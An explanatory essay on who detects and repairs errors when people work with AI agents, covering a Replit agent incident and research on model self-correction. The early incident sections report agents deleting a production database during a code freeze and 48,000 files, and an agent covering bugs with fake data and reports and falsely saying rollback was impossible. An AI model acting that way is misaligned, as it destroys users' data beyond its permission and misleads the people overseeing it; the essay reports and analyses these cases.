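# Who Corrects the Errors When People Work with AI

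## What error recovery involves and who can do it

Error recovery means noticing an error, finding its cause, repairing its effects, telling the people it affects and finishing the task. An error is a wrong action, statement or state that may cause the task to fail if nobody corrects it. In a chat with an AI model, the error is usually a wrong answer, which the person reading it can reject. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by editing files or operating a website, so its errors can change things outside the conversation before anyone reads its output. Every agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps its history and can check or restart it. The model, the harness and the person can each do part of the recovery, and who does what varies a good deal between incidents.

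### A deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to a project of Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. The agent came from Replit, whose online service lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language. Lemkin was trying out the service and posting about it as he went. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent had instructions to change nothing without human approval.

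Lemkin noticed the loss himself. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he raised the possibility in a post on returning to the project between sessions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* dates the discovery to the ninth day of the trial and adds that he then asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission. The agent's reply was yes, followed by a list of what it had done. Neither outlet mentions an alert from the service or a message from the agent before he asked.

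The cause took longer to establish. When Lemkin questioned the agent, its output attributed the deletion to unauthorised commands and to having "panicked" at empty query results. This is weak evidence because a model will produce such an explanation on request, and "panicked" describes a human state rather than a fault an engineer can fix. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful diagnosis in a post reproduced by SFist (2025). He wrote that an agent in the development environment had been able to delete data from the production database, which held live records, and that this "should never be possible".

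The agent wrongly said that a database rollback was impossible and that all earlier versions had been destroyed. Replit has a rollback feature that returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The Register and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* both quote Lemkin's July 19 post saying that the rollback had worked after all. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad as saying the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Missing documentation would explain the false answer without any intent to deceive.

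News reports disagree about who restored the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually. Fast Company, in a passage quoted in the University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit, and SFist mentions a backup. Lemkin's posts reconcile most of these accounts. Replit's software held the earlier copy, which would have gone unused if Lemkin had believed the agent. He ran the rollback against its advice, as Jack Vanlightly also recounts on his blog.

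Lemkin went back to work on July 19. The Register reports that the next day, the agent broke a new code freeze within seconds of his posting that Replit had no way to enforce one. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, and promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing the code. All three are changes to the harness. Much of the detail in this case comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, which The Register said only appeared to show Replit's output, but Masad confirmed the deletion in a public reply.

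### Five stages and three parties

The incident can be divided into five stages. Noticing is finding out that something is wrong, and locating is tracing it to a cause. Repairing is undoing the effects. Disclosing is the agent telling the user that it made an error, what the error did, and what can still be saved. Finishing is completing the interrupted task. The stages can happen in a different order, and a failure at one can block another, as the false statement about rollback nearly did.

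The model, the harness or a person can handle each stage. "Person" includes the vendor's engineers as well as the user. The table gives examples of what each of the three can contribute.

| Stage | Model | Harness | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Stops at an unexpected tool result | Raises an alert or fails a test | Finds records missing |
| Locate | Goes back over its own commands | Keeps a log of every action | Reads the log or questions the model |
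| Repair | Reverses the change | Restores a checkpoint | Orders the restore or redoes the work |
| Disclose | Reports the error in its reply | Shows a warning | Tells colleagues or customers |
| Finish | Resumes from a sound state | Restarts the run | Takes over the task or abandons it |

The roles in recovery were different in a second incident from the same month. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, asked Google's Gemini command-line tool to move some files into a new folder and then could not find them there. According to ITPro, the model reviewed its commands and reported that the command to create the folder had probably failed silently and that it had misread the later move commands as successful. It could not look for the files and repair the error because the harness's security constraints kept it inside the project directory.

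An AI agent can also disclose an error without undoing the damage. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. Such an apology does not restore the files, but it gives the user a reason to start looking for a backup. Lemkin was given no such reason until he asked.

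People also decide in advance how closely they want to watch for errors. Claude Code has settings that make the agent ask before it takes certain actions, and Fortune (2026) found that some programmers prefer to let it decide more on its own, partly because that saves time. Fewer approvals mean fewer chances to stop an error before it takes effect. Programmers may later spend the saved time on repairs, depending on how often the agent makes mistakes and how easily its actions can be reversed.

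### Work that falls on people silently

When an agent stops, reports a failure and asks what to do, the person knows that something needs fixing. Often the agent doesn't report the failure, and the person has to find it first. Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that Replit's agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and he later described a database of 4,000 records filled with fictional people. He had to discover each fabrication himself. He told Fortune afterwards that, with hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claims about the database.

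People may also know they are correcting errors without anyone counting the effort. TechTarget puts Lemkin's trial at 100 hours, a figure that does not separate building from checking. One of the lessons he posted was "Accept your new role as QA engineer", meaning the person who tests software for faults. Researchers have begun to measure this verification burden, the time and attention people spend checking whether AI output is right, but reports of a model's scores rarely include it.

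First-pass accuracy, the share of tasks a system does correctly from a clean start, doesn't measure any part of error recovery. Suppose two systems each get 80 out of 100 tasks right. The first stops at each of its 20 failures and reports what went wrong, while the second delivers all 100 tasks as finished. A user who needs correct work has to look into 20 tasks with the first system and check all 100 with the second, assuming the first can be trusted to report every failure. On long tasks, an early error can spoil later steps, so finding it late also means redoing more work.

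Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the gap in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents, rose from about 20% at its launch in August 2024 to over 90% within eighteen months. Yet they cite evidence that human project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that pass such benchmarks, so a maintainer still has to work out whether a passing patch is acceptable. They also cite experiments in which Sylvain Daronnat and colleagues found that predictable errors can matter more than raw accuracy, because people learn to compensate for systematic errors but cannot do so for random ones. Two agents with equal scores could therefore create different amounts of work for people, even if neither ever reported a failure.

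### Who starts a repair and who completes it

Sociologists had terms for classifying correction long before chatbots existed. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, studied recordings of naturally occurring talk. They chose the word "repair" over "correction" because speakers also stop to search for a name, or rephrase something that contained no audible mistake. Many audible mistakes also go unrepaired.

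Their main distinction is between starting a repair and completing it. In one transcript, Ken asks whether Al is here today and Dan says yes. After two seconds, Roger asks, "He is?", and Dan revises his answer to "Well he was." Roger started that repair and Dan completed it. All four combinations of speaker and listener occur, and some repairs fail. Speakers start most repairs themselves and usually complete them within the same turn. When a listener starts one, the speaker still usually makes the correction, but it takes more turns.

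Schegloff and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the order in which speakers and listeners get chances to make a repair. The speaker can make one while still talking or in the short gap afterwards. The listener's chance comes in the next turn, and the speaker has another in the turn after that. Listeners rarely interrupt to start a repair, and they often wait slightly longer than they need to, which gives the speaker another chance. The "preference" for self-correction refers to this pattern. According to a footnote, the term describes how turns are organised, not anyone's motives, so the paper is not evidence that people dislike being corrected.

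The same distinction applies to AI. A model that fixes its code after a user reports a crash has completed a repair that a person started, whereas in unaided self-correction the model revises its work with no outside signal that anything is wrong. Listeners' prompts also vary in how precisely they identify the problem. "Huh?" leaves the speaker to find the trouble, while repeating the doubtful word identifies it. Similarly, a user who types "that's wrong" has only noticed an error, while one who quotes the faulty line has also located it. Nearly all the repairs in the recordings began within three turns of the trouble, but an agent's error may surface much later, which weakens the comparison.

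There is little evidence about what people want from a machine partner. Zhu and colleagues recommend "shared repair", in which agent and user divide responsibility for recovering from a breakdown. They base this mainly on one experiment, in which they report that users liked sharing the burden best, the agent adapting next best, and adapting by themselves least.

In *Break, Repair, Learn, Break Less*, Foosherian, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2022) showed screenshots of conversations to 26 workers from three factories, two in Italy and one in the Netherlands. In each conversation, a chatbot failed to recognise a worker's term and offered two alternatives, and the worker picked the right one. After this successful repair, the chatbot, the worker or both would learn the other's wording so that the same breakdown did not recur. Each participant compared these three arrangements in pairs. From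 their choices, a statistical model estimated a 61.3% probability that shared learning would be chosen over leaving the learning to the worker, and a 60.7% probability that leaving it to the chatbot would be chosen over leaving it to the worker.

Workers preferred sharing the adapting with the chatbot to leaving it all to the chatbot by only 50.6% to 49.4%. Foosherian and colleagues report that difference as statistically significant, which is hard to believe for such an even split among 26 people. The safer reading is that workers did not want to do all the adapting and were close to indifferent about doing some of it. Those who chose to do the learning themselves rather than share it tended to cite efficiency. None of the participants was recovering from a real failure, and a misunderstood word in a factory chatbot is much less serious than a deleted database.

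### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will try to remove them, but will still leave them the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft.

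Both jobs are harder than they look. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only been watching may have a novice's skill when taking over. Operators take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary running. They also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to form. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build one. Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Lemkin, who came back between sessions to a project that had changed while he was away, was in much the same position as an operator called in without a current picture of the process, and he got most of his information from the agent that had caused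 the damage.

Automation can make monitoring even harder by hiding faults. A controller that keeps compensating for a drifting variable can "camouflage" a failure until the drift is beyond control, and Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. An agent that fills a broken application with invented records similarly hides the fault. Bainbridge also reports an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

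Bainbridge's paper argues from industrial experience, and parts of it apply poorly to work with AI. Supervising a coding agent involves nothing like the fine timing needed to adjust a control valve by hand. Her point about knowledge is more relevant. People come to understand a process by working on it and seeing the results, and they recall that understanding more easily the more often they use it. Programmers who stop writing code may therefore find it harder to judge an agent's code. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. She expected the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, to require perhaps the greatest investment in training.

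## Asking a model to check its own answer

The easiest way to shift error correction from people to a model is to send the model's answer back and ask it to look for mistakes. This takes only one or two more calls to the model, and nobody has to write a test or read the answer first.

In 2023 several groups reported that asking a model to check its own answer worked. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model answers, writes feedback on its answer, revises, and repeats. Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, has a model write a reflection after a failed attempt and includes it in the prompt for the next one. Geunwoo Kim and colleagues used a similar review loop and reported improvements of about 7% on school mathematics problems and about 15% on commonsense questions.

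### Reviewing with and without the correct answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced many of these gains to the use of the benchmark's correct answers to decide when to stop. Kim's and Shinn's groups had ended the loop once an answer was correct and sent only wrong answers back for another round. Review could therefore never turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the model never had to judge whether its answer was right, as it would have to when a user doesn't already know the answer.

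Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the answer key. They used GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics word problems; CommonSenseQA, with 1,221 multiple-choice questions; and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 answered all of them. To save money, the other models answered random samples of 200 from each of the larger sets. In each review, the model criticised its previous answer, then answered the question again with the criticism in view. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

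| Model (2023) | Benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Review stopped by the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
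| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not run |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | not run |
| Llama-2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not run |
| Llama-2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not run |

Every score rose with the key, but none rose without it, and after two rounds without it every score was lower than at the start. The gains with the key need some care to interpret on multiple-choice questions, because once the key shows that a model's first choice was wrong, the model can rule it out and guess again.

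The transcripts show that review can fix an error or introduce one. One problem asks what Christina will spend on party bags at $2 each if she needs 0.75 bags for each of 16 invited guests. GPT-3.5 first discounted for absent guests twice and got $18, then corrected this to $24 on review. Another problem asks what Terry spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and they are sold at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but on review changed it to $37.50.

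The wording of the request explains some of the lost accuracy. GPT-3.5's prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are problems. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. When asked only to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point on each benchmark after two rounds, or one question in 200. Llama-2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K with the same wording. The evidence that review harmed the stronger models is therefore weak, but there is no sign that it helped them.

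Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from better instructions or extra attempts. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, while the feedback prompt told the model to identify any that were missing. Moving that requirement into the first prompt raised coverage from 53.0% to 81.8%, compared with 61.1% after review of the original answers. Reviewing the improved answers lowered coverage to 75.1%. In another test, copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's solutions reached 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent answers. A review method therefore has to beat both a clear first prompt and a majority vote that uses the same number of responses.

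### When a second look pays

Whether review raises a score depends on three numbers. Let *A* be the accuracy of the first answers, *c* the chance that review fixes a wrong answer, and *d* the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

accuracy after review = *A*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *A*)*c*

The first term counts the right answers that the model keeps after review, and the second counts the wrong answers that it corrects. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the formula in this form in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, using different names for the rates.

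Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and then reviews its answers. If the review fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 6% of the right ones, it fixes 40 and spoils 48, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%. This happens even though the model is more than three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

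Review helps only if *c* is greater than *d* × *A*/(1 − *A*). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the multiplier *A*/(1 − *A*) grows quickly, from 3 when 75% of the first answers are right to 19 when 95% are. Better models therefore need much lower rates of spoiling to benefit. With the rates in the example, a model that starts at 50% would gain seven points, while one that starts at 95% would lose nearly five.

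Yang and colleagues measured this effect on GSM8K. Review raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%, although the model changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo did this to only 3.2% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had few wrong answers to fix and fixed under a quarter of them. The researchers also changed the prompt to try to make Llama3-8B fix more wrong answers and lose fewer right ones. Averaged over three benchmarks, a prompt that encouraged criticism raised the share of wrong answers fixed from 29.3% to 48.7%, but it also raised the share of right answers lost from 9.1% to 32.2%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered both shares.

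Scores before and after review don't show how often a model fixes its wrong answers or spoils its right ones. GPT-4's first review on GSM8K lowered its number of right answers from 191 out of 200 to 183. Reitich calculates that it could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17.

### What outside feedback adds

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), by Tyen and colleagues, tested whether models could find the first mistake in written-out reasoning. The best model, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time, on cases where people without special expertise largely agreed. The models did better at fixing an error when given its location, so finding the error seemed to be the hard part at the time.

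Outside feedback supplies some of that missing knowledge. If a program fails a test, the model learns that something is wrong, and the error message may show where. If the program passes, the harness can keep it and skip the review. With a perfect test, *d* falls to zero and review cannot lower the score. Huang and colleagues used the answer key as the test for GPT-4 on GSM8K. No right answers were lost, and four corrections raised the number of right answers from 191 to 195.

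Real feedback is less complete than an answer key, but it can still help. CRITIC, by Zhibin Gou and colleagues (2023), has a model check its answers with tools such as search engines and calculators before revising. Huang and colleagues cite it as evidence that models check and correct their answers better with such tools, and note that Gou's group had already found self-correction to be much weaker without them. Huang and colleagues make the same point about code, where Xinyun Chen and colleagues improved programs by running them and giving the model the results. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, similarly concluded that self-correction works where reliable external feedback is available, or after large-scale fine-tuning for the purpose.

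*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models corrected their errors when told only whether their first answer was right. The test used 709 four-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, GPT-4o did about as well as guessing, and Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only about 17%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers. For the weaker models, most of the benefit came from being told which answers were already right.

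Feedback that is often wrong can be worse than none. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by Mistral for each of 500 arithmetic problems and asked it to solve them again. Llama corrected 32 of its wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Both models received extra information, but only Mistral got it from a model that was better at the task.

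A model can also be an unreliable reviewer of its own work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model call answered, another reviewed the answer, and the first then revised it. When the same model did both jobs, it found more errors than any other reviewer in the experiment, but it also rejected 35% of the right answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Each useful repair took 6.6 rejections, compared with 2.3 when the reviewer came from a different model family. The damage stayed small mainly because the answering model returned the same answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections. A model that changed its answers more readily after rejections would have scored lower than with no review.

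### The same error in the user's text

A model that doesn't correct its own error may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. If a model replies "2" when a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but ends its turn without correcting the same claim in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

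The errors included slips on trivial questions, faulty steps planted in GSM8K solutions, and real mistakes by other models. Tsui defined a model's blind spot as one minus the ratio of its accuracy when the error is its own to its accuracy when the error is a user's. A model that reaches the right answer 30% of the time after its own error and 60% of the time after a user's has a blind spot of 50%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models on which the experiment could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

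Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The effect was large in Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without extended reasoning. Without reasoning, it recovered from 11.7% of planted errors. Appending "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, about the same as with reasoning switched on. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to solve most of these cases.

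Tsui attributes the blind spot largely to training data. Ordinary collections of example replies consist almost entirely of polished answers. In each collection he examined, at least half of the examples contain no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". These words are very common in data written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of that data cut its blind spot by 76.0% on mathematical tasks, even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. This suggests that the model learned a general habit of revisiting its answers rather than more mathematics.

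The 64.5% comes from planted errors, which the model might never have made and many of which are easy to fix, so it doesn't estimate how often models miss their own errors in use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The experiment also provides little evidence about the downsides of using "Wait" routinely, because he added it only where he knew there was an error. It measures something close to *c* in the formula and leaves *d* unknown.

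### Training models to go back

Researchers have also tried to train models to correct themselves. SCoRe, by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Simply rewarding a correct second answer can teach the model to give its best answer first and then repeat it. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to what the original model would have written, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first.

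Yang and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a model on questions paired with a right or wrong first answer, so that it learned to give the correct final answer in either case. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this made the model more likely to keep right answers and more likely to correct wrong ones. Their prompts had not improved both rates. Others have extended the idea to agents by training them on runs that include recovery from an error.

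Reasoning models do much of their correcting before anyone sees an answer. They write out their working first, often at length, and developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. In the working, a model may write "Wait", reject a step and try another route. Speakers in Schegloff's recordings made similar repairs within their own turn, before a listener could object. Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some recovered from their own errors slightly more often than from a user's.

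Backtracking is only a rough signal of a mistake. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning by giving it partial solutions with and without a planted error. "Wait" followed 47.1% of the faulty solutions before training and 73.7% afterwards, so training strengthened a habit the model already had. After sound solutions, its frequency also rose, from 19.9% to 25.4%. At the post-training rates, if one partial solution in ten contained an error, about three-quarters of the "Waits" would follow sound work. A needless check does little harm if the model then confirms its work, but much more if the model changes it.

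The word may also mislead researchers who count corrections. Human experts labelled 60 sentences from the same training process, weighted to represent the whole, and found that the share containing a real revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. Two language models judged the same sentences, and one model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. More self-correction also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), some training methods that produced a lot of self-correction had lower final accuracy than methods that produced less.

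### Tests on newer models

The conclusion in Huang and colleagues' title no longer holds for every model and task. Newer models often improve their answers without outside feedback, especially when they can check an answer against explicit conditions. A narrower claim has held up better, that asking a model to review its answer does not reliably help when the model has no good way to tell whether the answer is right. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, still states that unaided self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning.

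Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues provide the best evidence for the more optimistic side in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). They tested models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on six benchmarks, with no tools or answer keys. The clearest gains came on SAT problems, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Such an assignment can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Reviewing their own answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

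*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports more mixed results for 29 open models on yes-or-no reading questions, GSM8K and questions about cause and effect. Having a model review its own answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 on reading questions. The table applies the formula to some of the newer results, with *c* and *d* calculated from the published counts or percentages. BBEH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions.

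| Test | Model and task | First answer | After review | Wrong answers fixed (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73.7% | 0.0% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 19.6% | 37.9% |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 3.5% |
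| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16.0% | 27.3% |
| Zhang | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 86.1% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| Zhang | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 92.2% | 27.3% | 2.5% |

The rates depend on both the model and the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on SAT, but it did so with more than a third of them on BBEH. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose slightly on Humanity's Last Exam even though it lost over a quarter of its right answers. Someone who had accepted one of those answers would have been better off not asking for a review. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is close to the worked example. It was about ten times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and its score still fell slightly. This result should be read with some caution because Zhang capped the length of the model's reasoning,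 and about half of its first attempts hit the limit.

Some of the large gains may also have less to do with self-correction than they appear to. Zhang's largest improvement on GSM8K was for Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. Yang and colleagues had measured the earlier Llama3-8B at 71.0% on the same benchmark before any review, so something in Zhang's first prompt or answer format probably lowered the model's initial score. This is the weak-first-prompt problem that Huang and colleagues described. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with using the same amount of computation to generate several independent answers and take a vote.

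Tao and colleagues compared having models review their answers with having them answer again from scratch. On the four-choice mathematics questions, review was statistically indistinguishable from a fresh attempt for four of five models, and worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about the order of events, review raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 53.0% to 54.8%. That gain is statistically significant in the paper's results, although its text says that no model made such a gain. Two newer models scored slightly lower after reviewing their answers to the mathematics questions, with GPT-5.2 falling from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%.

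People did better than the models under the same procedure. Paid online workers without special expertise raised their average accuracy on the mathematics questions from 83.0% to 88.0% when they reviewed their own answers. They changed fewer answers than the models did, and a larger share of their changes were improvements. The prompt may have put the models at a disadvantage, because it presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked whether they agreed. On a separate task of rating film reviews, all five models got worse after checking their answers. Telling them to change an answer only if they found a specific error made the decline smaller but did not eliminate it.

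For agents, wrong actions are the more relevant errors. In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 968 conversations in which a model uses software tools for a user. They planted errors by the user and the assistant, then asked 12 models either to diagnose someone else's conversation or to find and repair mistakes in their own earlier tool use. The models identified users' errors reliably but struggled with the assistant's, and they did much worse when the conversation was presented as their own. This matches Tsui's pattern in a setting much closer to an agent's work. An agent partway through a task is always reading a history it wrote itself, so asking it to check that history puts it in the position where these models did worst.

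## Long tasks in which early errors affect later steps

Long tasks offer so many chances for error that even rare errors become likely. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this point to argue that language models of the usual kind were "doomed". These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to the formula on his slides, quoted by PPC Land, if each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors".

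### How small error rates multiply

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of an agent's task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes only 37% of 100-step tasks without an error.

Now suppose that someone or something repairs a share *r* of the errors. A step does lasting damage only if it goes wrong and stays unrepaired, so

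success over *n* steps = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired (*r*) | Lasting errors per step | Success on 100 steps | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). With no repair, the success rate falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. This is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference on a short test, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect.

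Short tests can also hide how often an agent fails on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 85% of 8-step tasks but only 52% of 32-step tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) warns companies that passing a test of typical length is little evidence of how an agent will do twenty steps further on.

### What the formula leaves out

LeCun's formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that errors are independent and that one unrepaired error ruins the task. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute this account for text, citing studies in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, while the rest became more predictable as the text grew. Accuracy would then fall more slowly than the formula predicts. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026)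 accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems that check their output as they go.

Repairs also take extra steps. The 100-step task above contains one error on average, so if fixing it took ten more steps, the agent would take about 110. At *r* = 0.9, these extra steps hardly change the success rate, but they make the task take longer. Some errors cannot be repaired at all, such as deleting files that have no backup.

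Checking can also do harm, as it did when models reviewed their own answers, so over a long task a check must very rarely spoil steps that are already right. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and a check on every step repairs 90% of those errors. The agent would complete 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time if the check never spoiled a right step, but only 55% of the time if it spoiled one in 200. If it spoiled more than about nine in 1,000, the agent would do better without it.

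The assumption that errors are independent matters most for recovery. If an error makes later errors more likely, leaving it uncorrected does more harm than the formula implies.

### Errors in the model's own history

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that a model should rarely get wrong. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user gives a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the totals after those two turns are 88 and 57. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs and the user supplies the plan, so the task tests only execution, meaning carrying out steps already decided.

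Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families answered without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. A constant error rate would need to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit well with a nearly perfect start. The models had almost no trouble looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when these were tested separately, but they struggled to keep the total up to date while doing both.

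Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The length of the text might have caused the decline, or earlier errors might have led to new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so any differences in accuracy between them had to come from the errors.

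Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, and the more there were, the further it fell. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Their scoring counts a turn as right if the model adds the new number correctly to the previous total, even when that total is wrong, so the drop in accuracy reflects only new errors.

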